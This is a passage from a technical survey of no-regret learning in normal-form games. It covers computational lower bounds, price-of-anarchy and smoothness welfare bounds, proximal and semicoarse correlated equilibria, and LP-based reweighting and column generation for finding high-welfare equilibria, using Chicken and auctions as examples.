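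Because of the orthogonality, later additions do not change the payoffs the players have already seen, so deterministic rules would make the same choices if they faced the finished matrix from the start. Tsuchiya also keeps one entry $i_*$ of every $u_t$ and one entry $j_*$ of every $v_t$ equal to 1. Row $i_*$ of the finished matrix is then all zeros, while each of player 1's first $k$ strategies earns −1/3 against column $j_*$. Each of the first $k$ rounds therefore adds 1/3 to the sum of the regrets.

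The construction ends when no entry can stay equal to 1. The orthogonality conditions eliminate about half of the remaining candidates each round, so the construction lasts about $\log_2 m$ rounds.

The CCE error of the average joint play is the largest regret divided by $T$, so no deterministic pair of rules can guarantee an error of smaller order than $\ln m/T$ once $T$ exceeds $\ln m$. The 2026 upper bound therefore depends optimally on $T$ and $m$ when there are two players. It is not known whether the $\sqrt n$ in that bound is necessary.

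If the players have different numbers of actions, $m_1\ge m_2$, the lower bound becomes $\sqrt{\ln m_1\ln m_2}$, provided that $m_2$ is large enough compared with $\ln m_1$. Some such condition is needed, because when one player has only two actions, Tsuchiya gives a pair of rules that keeps both regrets below a constant however many actions the other player has. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use private randomness to choose their mixed strategies.

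### Lower bounds from computation

Even players who know the whole game in advance may be unable to compute a good sequence of strategies quickly. If all players had low regret after a single round, their strategies would form an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is hard to compute in general games. Over $T$ rounds, they can instead use an equal mixture of $T$ product profiles.

In a two-player game, every CE is a mixture of at most $m$ product profiles. Each action recommended to player 1 gives one profile, which pairs that action with the conditional distribution of player 2's recommendation. The best CE of Chicken, for instance, mixes four profiles equally. In three, driver 1 yields and driver 2 yields with probability 2/3, and in the fourth, driver 1 dares and driver 2 yields. Linear programming finds an exact CE in polynomial time, so about $m$ suitably weighted profiles are always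 enough.

Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games*, give evidence that no efficient algorithm can succeed with far fewer iterations. They consider algorithms with two stages. The first stage solves a sum-of-squares relaxation, an easier problem whose solutions need not correspond to real strategies. As a parameter called the degree increases, the relaxation becomes more accurate but takes more computation to solve. The second stage turns the relaxed solution into actual strategies. It cannot look at the game again, but it may submit candidates to an oracle that accepts or rejects each one.

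They prove two results for algorithms of this kind in two-player games.

- If the error must be as small as some fixed power of $1/m$, finding a mixture of $m^{1-o(1)}$ profiles, which is nearly $m$, takes either a degree that grows faster than any power of $\ln m$ or a number of proposals exponential in $m$.
- If the error need only be as small as some power of $1/\ln m$, finding a mixture of $\ln m$ profiles takes either a degree of order $\ln m/\ln\ln m$ or $m^{\Omega(\ln m)}$ proposals. This number grows faster than any polynomial.

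The proof uses a large family of games that have the same relaxed solution, but no two of them share an equilibrium of the required form. The first stage cannot distinguish the games, and each rejected proposal rules out only one of them.

Unlike Tsuchiya's bound, which assumes that the players do not know the payoff matrix, these bounds hold even if the players know the game in advance and coordinate before play starts. However, they apply only to a restricted method of computation, so they do not prove that every polynomial-time algorithm fails. They also have no counterpart for two-player zero-sum games, where linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium, a single product profile, in polynomial time.

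The argument does not seem to extend to CCE, because it relies on deviations that replace some recommendations and keep others. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) notes that no non-trivial lower bound is known for computing a CCE as a mixture of even two product profiles, unless one also demands high welfare. More is known about games played on a tree. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2023 how to turn any two-player game into a larger tree-form game, so that a CCE of the larger game that mixes few enough profiles yields a Nash equilibrium of the original. If Nash equilibria are hard to compute, polynomial-time learners cannot reach a CCE of every such tree-form game in very few rounds.

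## Welfare proofs for the learning rules alone

A game can have many coarse correlated equilibria (CCE), and the convergence theorems do not determine which one the players reach. If nobody selects among them, a welfare guarantee based on regret alone has to hold for the worst one.

### The price of anarchy

Let $w_{\max}$ be the highest social welfare of any joint action, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by $w_{\max}$, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits the price of anarchy to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou and the price of stability to Anshelevich and colleagues. Like many papers, it inverts both ratios, so larger numbers mean a greater loss of welfare.

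The price of anarchy depends on the kind of equilibrium. In Chicken, the maximum welfare is $w_{\max}=12$. The worst Nash equilibrium has welfare 9, which gives a price of anarchy of 0.75, and the worst CCE has welfare 7.2, which gives 0.6.

Early price-of-anarchy proofs covered Nash equilibria, which learners need not reach. In 2008 Blum, Hajiaghayi, Ligett and Roth proved for several classes of games that when players have vanishing external regret, the average outcome meets the bounds for Nash equilibria, even if play never settles. In 2009 Roughgarden identified the property that many such proofs relied on and called it smoothness.

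### Smooth games

A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, with $\lambda>0$ and $\mu>-1$, if some joint action $a^*$ with $w(a^*)=w_{\max}$ satisfies, for every joint action $a$,

$$\sum_p u_p(a^*_p,a_{-p}) \;\ge\; \lambda\,w_{\max}-\mu\,w(a).$$

The left side is the sum of what each player would get by switching alone to her part of the best joint action. If current welfare is low enough, this sum exceeds the players' current total payoff, so at least one of them would gain by switching. Both sides are linear in each player's mixed strategy, so the inequality also holds for product profiles.

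**Theorem.** In a $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth game, average welfare over $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w(s^t)\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,w_{\max}-\frac{1}{1+\mu}\cdot\frac1T\sum_p R_p .$$

*Proof.* Each player earned at least what $a^*_p$ would have earned her in every round, minus her external regret $R_p$. Adding over the players and applying smoothness in each round gives

$$\sum_t w(s^t)\;\ge\;\sum_t\sum_p u_p(a^*_p,s^t_{-p})-\sum_p R_p\;\ge\;\lambda T w_{\max}-\mu\sum_t w(s^t)-\sum_p R_p .$$

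Moving the $\mu$ term to the left and dividing by $(1+\mu)T$ proves the claim. ∎

The players do not need to know $a^*$, and they may all use different learning rules.

In Chicken, $a^*$ is (yield, yield). If one driver yields and the other dares, the switching payoffs are 2 and 6. After a crash they are 2 and 2. Smoothness therefore requires

$$12\lambda-12\mu\le 12,\qquad 12\lambda-9\mu\le 8,\qquad 12\lambda\le 4 .$$

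The best ratio is 0.6, at $\lambda=1/3$ and $\mu=-4/9$. Average welfare is then at least 7.2 minus 1.8 times the drivers' total average regret. Low regret alone cannot guarantee more, because it is consistent with the worst correlated equilibrium (CE), which has welfare of exactly 7.2.

Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, note that a linear program finds the best smoothness bound for a game with an explicit payoff table. Finding the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria is NP-hard even with two players.

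### The factor 5/2 for linear delays

Suppose that drivers choose routes made up of several roads, and that a road $e$ with $x_e$ cars delays each of them by $\alpha_e x_e+\beta_e$, where $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_e$ are not negative. The total delay is $C(a)=\sum_e x_e(\alpha_e x_e+\beta_e)$. Let $a^*$ minimise it, with $x^*_e$ cars on road $e$. A driver who switches alone to her route in $a^*$ finds at most $x_e+1$ cars on each road, herself included. Adding up the delays $c_p$ that the drivers would face after such switches gives

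$$\sum_p c_p(a^*_p,a_{-p})\;\le\;\sum_e x^*_e\bigl(\alpha_e(x_e+1)+\beta_e\bigr)\;\le\;\tfrac53\,C(a^*)+\tfrac13\,C(a).$$

The second step uses the inequality $y(z+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2$, which holds for all non-negative integers $y$ and $z$. For $y=1$ it reduces to $(z-1)(z-2)\ge0$, which holds for whole numbers of cars but fails at $z=1.5$.

For costs, the theorem's argument gives the ratio $\lambda/(1-\mu)$, which here is $\tfrac53/(1-\tfrac13)=\tfrac52$. Average total delay is therefore at most 5/2 times the minimum, plus 3/2 times the drivers' total average regret. Anagnostides and Sandholm trace the analysis of these games to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias in 2005.

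A game with three drivers and six roads attains the factor 5/2. Every road's delay equals the number of cars on it. Driver $i$ can take a short route, $\{g_i,h_i\}$, or a long one, $\{g_{i+1},h_{i-1},h_{i+1}\}$, with indices wrapping around from 3 to 1. If all three take short routes, no two cars share a road and the total delay is 6, which is the minimum. If all three take long routes, each driver has a delay of 5 and the total is 15. If one driver then switches to her short route, she shares $g_i$ with one other car and $h_i$ with two, so her delay is still $2+3=5$. The long routes are therefore a Nash equilibrium with 5/2 times the minimum total delay.

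Gradient ascent reaches the best outcome from every starting point except the one in which all three drivers always take the long route. If the other two drivers take their short routes with probabilities $q$ and $r$, the short route saves a driver $2(q+r)$, so she shifts towards it unless both others always take the long route.

### Where smoothness bounds are weak

A smoothness bound cannot exceed the welfare of the worst CCE, so it cannot establish that learners reach $w^*$ unless all CCEs have the same welfare. In Chicken, the bound guarantees a welfare of 7.2, while gradient ascent ends at 9 or 9.33 and $w^*$ is 10.5. Getting closer to $w^*$ requires a further step, such as choosing weights on past rounds of play.

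In some games the bound is vacuous, and Anagnostides and Sandholm give Shapley's game as an example. Each player picks a number from 1 to 3. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match, player 2 earns 1 if his number is one higher (counting 1 as the successor of 3), and all other payoffs are 0. Take (1, 1) as the best joint action and suppose the players are at (1, 3), where welfare is 0. Neither would earn anything by playing 1, so $\lambda$ cannot be positive. A randomised target, in which player 2 mixes equally between 1 and 2, gives a ratio of 1/3. But every CCE has welfare of at least 2/3, since each player can secure 1/3 by choosing uniformly at random.

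Some other games also have useful ratios. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that a game built on ranking technologies is $(1,1)$-smooth, so learners get at least half the optimum. For auctions with many bidders, Anagnostides and Sandholm cite a result of Feldman and colleagues that if each bidder stays away with some constant probability, the ratio approaches 1 as the market grows, with a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$.

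The ratio also depends on how one measures payoffs. Adding 10 to every payoff in Chicken changes no incentive, but it raises the price of anarchy for CCE from 0.6 to $27.2/32=0.85$. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant also changes the ratio. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) avoids both problems by replacing the sum of payoffs with a weighted product, the Nash welfare. Its version of smoothness gives bounds that also cover CCE and do not change when a player's payoffs are shifted or rescaled.

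*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* suggests computing the price of anarchy before attributing a welfare loss to the learning algorithm. A loss within that ratio can come from the game's equilibria, but a larger loss means the players have not finished learning.

### Deviations that no fixed action can match

Gradient ascent can achieve higher welfare than the worst CCE because it has low regret against more than just deviations to fixed actions. The following game adapts an example from *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025).

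| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 1's choice never affects her own payoff. Suppose a mediator draws (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right), (Top, Middle) and (Bottom, Middle) with probability 1/4 each. Player 2 earns 1/2 on average, the same as he would earn by always playing Left or always playing Right. The distribution is therefore a CCE with welfare 0, while the maximum welfare is 1.

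Under gradient ascent, player 2 soon stops playing Middle. Middle gives him 0 in every round, while the payoffs of Left and Right sum to 1, so each step moves probability away from Middle. His low external regret then guarantees him about 1/2 per round, and welfare is at least 1/2 in the long run. The deviation that separates the two cases is to toss a coin between Left and Right whenever he would have played Middle. This gains him 1/2 on average each time, although switching to Left in every round, or to Right in every round, would gain him nothing.

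### Proximal correlated equilibrium

Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, prove that projected gradient ascent has low regret against a very large family of deviations. Each deviation comes from a function $f$ on the player's mixed strategies, which need not be convex or continuous (it must be lower semi-continuous, which ensures that the minimum below exists). The deviation replaces her strategy $s$ with

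$$\mathrm{prox}_f(s)=\arg\min_z\Bigl\{f(z)+\tfrac12\|z-s\|^2\Bigr\},$$

a strategy where $f$ is low and which is not too far from $s$. Different choices of $f$ give different deviations.

- If $f$ is 0 at one strategy $q$ and infinite elsewhere, the player always switches to $q$. This case is ordinary external regret.
- If $f$ is 0 on a closed set and infinite elsewhere, she moves to the nearest strategy in the set.
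- If $f$ is linear, she shifts her strategy by a fixed vector and projects the result back.
- Quadratic functions cover, after a simple reduction, every map $s\mapsto As+b$ with a symmetric matrix $A$ that sends valid strategies to valid strategies.

The proof changes one step of Zinkevich's argument. That argument tracks the squared distance to a fixed strategy $q$, but now the target $p^t=\mathrm{prox}_f(s^t)$ moves from round to round. Cai and colleagues track the minimum value itself, $M_f(s)=\min_z\{f(z)+\tfrac12\|z-s\|^2\}$. The old target $p^t$ is still a candidate in the next round's minimisation, and projection does not increase the distance to it, so

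$$M_f(s^{t+1})\le f(p^t)+\tfrac12\|s^t+\eta g^t-p^t\|^2=M_f(s^t)-\eta\langle g^t,p^t-s^t\rangle+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\|g^t\|^2 .$$

Rearranging gives a bound on the gain $\langle g^t,p^t-s^t\rangle$ from the deviation in round $t$, and all but the first and last $M_f$ terms cancel in the sum over rounds. On the set of mixed strategies $M_f$ varies by at most 1, so with $\eta=\sqrt{2/(mT)}$ the total gain is at most $\sqrt{2mT}$. This is the same bound as for external regret, and it holds for every $f$ at once.

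A proximal correlated equilibrium is a distribution over profiles of mixed strategies in which no player gains from any of these deviations. If all players use gradient ascent, their play is an approximate proximal correlated equilibrium with error at most $\sqrt{2m/T}$. Each player's bound holds whatever the others do, so players may use different step sizes. Mirror descent has a matching guarantee with its own divergence in place of the squared distance, so the guarantee for multiplicative weights covers a different family of deviations. For convex $f$, optimistic gradient ascent reduces the error to order $T^{-3/4}$.

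Cai and colleagues show that a deviation belongs to the family exactly when it is cyclically monotone, meaning that it behaves like the gradient of a convex function. Rotations are not cyclically monotone, so in rock-paper-scissors the theorem does not bound regret against replacing every move with the one that beats it.

### First-order equilibria

Proximal deviations involve one player at a time. Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, considers small changes in all players' strategies at once. Let $h$ be any smooth function of the whole profile $x$ of mixed strategies, and let each player move slightly in the direction in which $h$ rises fastest. If the players follow their payoff gradients continuously and never reach the boundary, $h$ changes at the rate

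$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\sum_p\bigl\langle\nabla_p h(x),\nabla_p u_p(x)\bigr\rangle ,$$

where $\nabla_p$ is the gradient in player $p$'s own strategy. The sum is also the players' total gain per unit of deviation along $h$. Averaged over time, it equals the total change in $h$ divided by the elapsed time, which goes to zero because $h$ is bounded. Ahunbay proves that discrete projected gradient ascent inherits the property with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if all players use the same step sizes, proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. At the boundary he projects either the deviation or the payoff gradient onto the directions that stay within the valid strategies. A distribution that meets the condition is a first-order CCE, called local if the deviation is projected and stationary if the payoff gradient is projected.

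The stationary version raises the guarantee for Chicken from 0.6 of the maximum welfare to 0.75. Let $h$ be the game's potential $P$, whose slope in each driver's direction is her advantage from yielding. The sum is then the squared length of the projected gradients, which cannot be negative. Its average can therefore vanish only if play is almost always near a profile where neither driver wants to move, which is a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of Chicken has welfare of at least 9, which is 0.75 of the maximum.

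The same reasoning gives a general recipe for welfare bounds. Suppose that a number $B$ and a function $h$ whose gradient never points out of the set of valid strategies satisfy

$$w(x)\;\ge\;B-\sum_p\bigl\langle\nabla_p h(x),\nabla_p u_p(x)\bigr\rangle\qquad\text{for every profile }x .$$

Since the average of the sum is at most a vanishing error, average welfare is at least $B$ minus that error. A smoothness proof is the special case

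$$h(x)=-\frac{1}{2(1+\mu)}\sum_p\|x_p-a^*_p\|^2 ,$$

in which $h$ measures closeness to the best joint action and $B=\lambda w_{\max}/(1+\mu)$. Ahunbay describes the search for such an $h$ as estimating a Lyapunov function, the name in the theory of dynamical systems for a quantity that changes in one direction as a system moves. Allowing functions other than squared distances can only improve the best $B$.

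### Semicoarse equilibrium and linear programming

Searching over all functions $h$ is difficult. Ahunbay and Bichler keep only the deviations that one can write as linear constraints on a distribution over joint actions, as for CE and CCE. A distribution is a semicoarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains from either of two kinds of replacement:

1. For some set $S$ of her actions, replace every action in $S$ with a uniformly random action outside $S$, and keep the others.
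2. For some cycle of her actions, replace every action on the cycle with one of its two neighbours, each with probability 1/2, and keep the others.

If $S$ contains all actions but one, the first kind is a fixed action, so every semicoarse equilibrium is a CCE. Every CE is semicoarse, because no replacement is profitable in a CE. With ten actions, each player has more than 550,000 of these constraints, but an equivalent linear program for two such players has only 370 variables and 201 equations. Minimising welfare in this program gives a lower bound on the long-run average welfare of players who use gradient ascent.

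The bound does not always improve. With two actions per player, semicoarse equilibrium coincides with CCE, so the program still returns 7.2 for Chicken. In the Moulin–Vial game, the even mixture of the three diagonal cells is semicoarse, although it uses Bottom a third of the time and Top always gives player 1 a higher payoff than Bottom. Her best deviation, swapping Top and Bottom, gains 2 in one cell and loses 2 in another, for no net gain. Gradient ascent from uniform strategies goes to (Top, Left) instead. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that proximal refinements can also be supported on strictly dominated strategies. It also shows that play with no swap regret can be chaotic, which is not visible in time averages.

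### First-price auctions

The refinement gains the most in auctions. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. If the seller counts as a player who receives the price, social welfare is the winner's value for the item. A CCE can lose welfare by giving the item to a bidder who doesn't value it most.

Suppose three bidders value the item at 1, a fourth values it at 0, and bidders may stay out. A mediator draws a number $b$ that is at most $z$ with probability $e^{-3}/(1-z)$, for $z$ between 0 and $1-e^{-3}$. If $b>0$, the three high-value bidders all bid $b$ and a random one wins. If $b=0$, which has probability $e^{-3}\approx0.05$, only the fourth bidder bids, and he wins the item for free. Each high-value bidder has an expected profit of $e^{-3}$. A high-value bidder who switched to a fixed bid $d$ of at most $1-e^{-3}$ would win with probability $e^{-3}/(1-d)$ and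 earn $1-d$ when he won, so his expected profit would also be $e^{-3}$. Higher bids earn less. The distribution is therefore a CCE, and its welfare is about 0.95 instead of 1.

It is not semicoarse, because a high-value bidder who bids a random amount between 0 and 1 whenever the mediator tells her to stay out wins those rounds with an average profit of 1/2.

The same kind of deviation prevents the three high-value bidders from all bidding low. Suppose they all bid the same amount $b$, so that each expects $(1-b)/3$. One of them can replace every bid below some threshold $t$ with a random bid between $t$ and 1, which wins with an average profit of $(1-t)/2$. If $t$ is just above the lowest bid in the plan, she gains about $(1-b)/6$ each time she replaces a bid. With only two high-value bidders, each already expects $(1-b)/2$, so the deviation breaks even.

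Ahunbay and Bichler prove the corresponding theorem for bids on an evenly spaced grid. With at least three bidders of the highest value, every joint action with positive probability in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which at least two of them bid their value or one grid step less. Gradient ascent therefore reaches the best welfare to within one grid step. Cai and colleagues point out that every CE of such an auction is also efficient, but some CCEs are not.

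With exactly two high-value bidders, the linear program on a grid of 50 steps finds semicoarse equilibria with bids far below the Nash equilibrium. If the bids are instead the squares $(k/50)^2$, which lie closer together at the low end, the numerical solutions concentrate on the two highest bids. The random replacement bid is then lower on average, so the deviation that previously broke even becomes profitable. Gradient ascent is sensitive both to the choice of grid and to duplicated actions, because an action with several copies gets a larger share of each step. CE and CCE are much less sensitive to the grid, and duplicating an action doesn't affect them.

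The results also apply to price competition between firms, where the lowest price wins all the customers. Take two firms with no costs and demand $1-p$ at price $p$. If both post the same random price, with density $1/\sqrt p$ between 0 and 1/4, each earns about 0.035, and a firm that switches to a fixed price earns at most 0.033. This is a CCE with an average price of 1/12, although competition should drive the price to zero. Profit here is strictly concave in the price, so two firms are enough for the theorem, and gradient ascent leads to prices within one step of cost.

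### Clairvoyant gradient ascent

The semicoarse and first-order bounds concern the standard gradient rule. Anagnostides and Sandholm instead change the rule to improve on the smoothness bound. In clairvoyant gradient ascent, each player steps along the payoffs she would receive against the strategies the others are about to play. The new strategies therefore have to satisfy

$$x_p^{t}=\mathrm{proj}\bigl(x_p^{t-1}+\eta\,g_p(x_{-p}^{t})\bigr)\qquad\text{for all players at once},$$

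where $g_p(x_{-p})$ is player $p$'s payoff vector and $\mathrm{proj}$ returns the nearest valid mixed strategy. For a small enough step, repeatedly substituting a guess into the right side converges quickly to a solution, and an approximate solution is enough. In matching pennies with $\eta=0.05$, the strategies spiral inwards by about 0.5 percent per round, as they do under the optimistic rule.

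Let $\delta_p^t$ be how much player $p$ could gain by a best reply in round $t$. Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that, for some positive constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$,

$$R_p\;\le\;\alpha-\gamma\sum_{t=1}^T(\delta_p^t)^2 .$$

Since $R_p\le\alpha$, the average joint play is a CCE with an error of order $1/T$. The negative term improves the welfare bound. Fix an $\varepsilon>0$. If play in some round is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium, welfare in that round is at least that of the worst such equilibrium. Otherwise, in every round some player could gain more than $\varepsilon$, so the players' regrets sum to at most $n\alpha-\gamma\varepsilon^2T$. Putting this into the smoothness theorem gives an average welfare of at least

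$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,w_{\max}+\frac{1}{1+\mu}\Bigl(\gamma\varepsilon^2-\frac{n\alpha}{T}\Bigr).$$

If the worst $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium has welfare above the smoothness bound, then after enough rounds, some round does too. Anagnostides and Sandholm add that most rounds exceed the bound on average, and that the method can output an approximate CCE with the improved welfare.

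The guaranteed improvement can be very small. In Chicken, if each driver yields with probability 0.475, welfare is about 7.2 and neither driver can gain more than about 0.3 by changing strategy alone, so $\varepsilon$ cannot usefully exceed 0.3. With its stated constants, the theorem then guarantees less than 0.001 above 7.2, although every Nash equilibrium has welfare of at least 9. Anagnostides and Sandholm leave open whether an efficient algorithm can always find a CCE with at least the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium.

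## Welfare proofs with a second optimisation over the distribution of play

Average joint play weights every round equally. The equilibrium conditions do not require this, so a central solver that has recorded the play can choose other weights, or add joint actions that the learners never played.

### New weights for past play

Suppose the learners have produced $T$ product profiles $s^1,\dots,s^T$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average external regret among the players, $\max_p R_p/T$, or 0 if that is negative. The solver picks a weight $\alpha_t$ for each round by a linear program:

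$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{t=1}^T \alpha_t\,w(s^t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t\bigl[g_p^t(j)-\langle s_p^t,g_p^t\rangle\bigr]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } p,j,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t=1,\quad \alpha_t\ge0 .$$

**Theorem.** The program has a solution, and the resulting mixture of profiles is an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) whose welfare is at least that of the average joint play $\bar x$.

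*Proof.* As in the proof for $\bar x$, the left side of the constraint for $p$ and $j$ is player $p$'s expected gain from committing to $j$, so the constraints hold exactly when the mixture is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE. With $\alpha_t=1/T$, each left side is at most $R_p/T\le\varepsilon$. The equal weights are therefore feasible, and the maximum is at least their welfare, $w(\bar x)$. ∎

The program needs little extra computation, because the learners have already computed the payoff vectors $g_p^t$, and the welfare of a profile is the sum of the players' expected payoffs $\langle s_p^t,g_p^t\rangle$. For the 100 drivers and ten roads, 11,513 rounds of multiplicative weights give a program with 11,513 unknowns and 1,000 incentive constraints. Some optimal solution puts positive weight on at most 1,001 rounds.

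If the learners have low swap regret, the solver can keep the stronger guarantee of an $\varepsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium (CE). It adds an unknown $z_p(i)$ for each player and action, with the constraints

$$z_p(i)\ \ge\ \sum_t\alpha_t\,s_p^t(i)\bigl[g_p^t(j)-g_p^t(i)\bigr]\ \text{ for all } p,i,j,\qquad \sum_i z_p(i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } p .$$

The smallest feasible $z_p(i)$ is the gain from the best replacement for action $i$, so the sum is the gain from the best replacement rule.

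The new weights describe a distribution that a mediator could use after the learners have played, and they leave that past play unchanged. Choosing the weights requires knowing every player's payoffs.

The increase in welfare depends on which profiles the solver has stored. If the drivers in Chicken have spent a third of the rounds in each of the three cells without a crash, as in Aumann's example, they have no regret and average welfare is 10. Changing the weights to 1/2 on (yield, yield) and 1/4 on each of the other two cells raises average welfare to $w^*=10.5$.

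Now suppose the solver has stored only the end points of two runs of gradient ascent, (yield, dare) and (dare, yield). Both have welfare 9, so every mixture of them has welfare 9. The program's solution is optimal only among mixtures of the stored profiles.

Early rounds, which are often far from equilibrium, can be useful here. Suppose the record also contains the first round of a run in which both drivers start by yielding with probability 0.9. This profile has welfare 11.34, but each driver would gain by daring. The program gives it weight 0.61 and splits the rest between the two pure equilibria. The resulting distribution has welfare of about 10.44, and neither driver has an incentive to deviate.

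*Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* notes that unequal weights correspond to a weighted form of regret, which researchers already use because it often works better in practice. Zhang, Lerer and Brown (2022), in *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization*, choose the weights during play. They give each new round the weight that minimises the sum of the squared positive regrets, and the error still falls at least as fast as order $1/\sqrt T$.

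Their rule raises welfare even though it does not use welfare to set the weights. In 100 random games with seven players, ten actions each and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, average welfare after 1,000 rounds was 4.16 with their rule and 3.50 with equal weights, which is also the expected welfare of a joint action picked at random. They suggest that rounds with high payoffs tend to have low regret and so get more weight. They add that the method cannot guarantee any particular equilibrium.

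### Which profile to add in Chicken

When a solver has stored only the two pure equilibria, the dual variables of the linear program can be used to find which other joint action would raise the best achievable welfare. The dual variable of an incentive constraint is the rate at which that welfare rises as the constraint is loosened.

With only (yield, dare) and (dare, yield) available, every mixture has welfare 9, so loosening the incentive constraints would not help and their dual variables are all 0. The reduced cost of a new joint action is the rate at which welfare would rise if the solver moved a little probability to it, after subtracting the welfare lost through any incentive constraints that this tightens. It is $12-9=3$ for (yield, yield) and $0-9=-9$ for a crash, so the solver adds (yield, yield).

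The program over three cells has the solution from before, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and welfare 10.5. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the prices of the constraints that stop drivers 1 and 2 from daring when told to yield. The other two constraints are slack, so their prices are 0. At the optimum, all three cells in use must be equally valuable after the price adjustment:

$$12-\lambda_1-\lambda_2 \;=\; 9+2\lambda_1 \;=\; 9+2\lambda_2 .$$

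At (yield, yield), each driver would gain 1 by daring, so we subtract $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ from the welfare of that outcome. At (yield, dare), driver 1 would lose 2 by daring, so we add $2\lambda_1$. The solution is $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.75$, and all three expressions equal 10.5.

| Joint action | Welfare | Adjustment at prices 0.75 | Modified welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (yield, yield) | 12 | −1.5 | 10.5 |
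| (yield, dare) | 9 | +1.5 | 10.5 |
| (dare, yield) | 9 | +1.5 | 10.5 |
| (dare, dare) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crash is the only joint action left, and its reduced cost is $0-10.5$. Nothing can improve the solution, which confirms that $w^*=10.5$.

The dual variables also give the extra welfare that an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium can reach, because loosening both constraints by $\varepsilon$ raises welfare by $(0.75+0.75)\varepsilon = 1.5\varepsilon$. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) calls the curve of the best welfare against the allowed error the "exploitability welfare frontier".

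### Column generation

The same steps work in any finite game. Let $\lambda_p(i,j)\ge0$ be the price of the constraint that stops player $p$ from replacing $i$ with $j$. The modified welfare of a joint action is its welfare minus the players' gains from deviating, each multiplied by its price:

$$\hat w_\lambda(a)=w(a)-\sum_p\sum_j\lambda_p(a_p,j)\,\bigl[u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(a)\bigr].$$

A solver that wants the best CE repeats three steps.

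1. Solve the linear program over the joint actions stored so far. This gives a welfare $t$ and a set of prices.
2. Find the joint action with the highest modified welfare at those prices.
3. If its modified welfare is above $t$, store it and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The method is called column generation because each joint action is a column of the full linear program. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) traces it to a 1958 paper by Ford and Fulkerson. The search in step 2 can ignore product profiles in which players randomise, because the modified welfare of such a profile is an average over joint actions and cannot exceed the modified welfare of the best joint action.

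Every round also produces an upper bound on $w^*$. Let $x^*$ be a CE with welfare $w^*$. No deviation gains anything under $x^*$, so subtracting priced gains cannot lower its value:

$$w^*=w(x^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim x^*}\bigl[\hat w_\lambda(a)\bigr]\;\le\;\max_a\hat w_\lambda(a).$$

In every round, $w^*$ therefore lies between $t$ and the highest modified welfare. In Chicken this range is 9 to 12 in the first round, and both ends equal 10.5 in the second. When the solver stops, the two ends are equal and the mixture is a best CE. The solver must stop eventually because every stored joint action has modified welfare at most $t$, so it never adds the same one twice. This argument does not give a polynomial bound on the number of rounds.

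The first linear program needs a feasible solution, and the learners' profiles provide one if the program allows their error $\varepsilon$ in the constraints. The solver then adds $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the constraints' dual variables to the upper bound. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2022) applies column generation to games played on a tree, starting instead from a single plan in which every player randomises uniformly at each decision.

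Step 2 is the difficult one because there are $m^n$ joint actions. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, suggest using an integer-programming solver for this step when no special method is available.

### The Barman–Ligett algorithm

Barman and Ligett proved that a polynomial number of searches for high modified welfare is enough to get close to $w^*$, even if each search is slightly off. Their method resembles Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, except that one solver keeps every player's regret table, adds an entry for lost welfare, and chooses the joint action.

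For payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret vector $r(a)$ of a joint action $a$ has $d=nm(m-1)+1$ coordinates.

- The coordinate for player $p$ and actions $i\ne j$ is $u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(a)$ if $a_p=i$, and 0 otherwise.
- The last coordinate is the welfare shortfall $w^*-w(a)$.

A distribution $x$ is a best CE exactly when every coordinate of $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim x}[r(a)]$ is at most 0. If every coordinate is at most $\varepsilon$, then $x$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CE with welfare at least $w^*-\varepsilon$. Here "$\varepsilon$-approximate CE" has its weaker meaning, in which a deviation replaces only one action.

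The algorithm starts from any joint action $a^0$ with $\bar r_0=r(a^0)$ and repeats the following for $t=1,\dots,N$.

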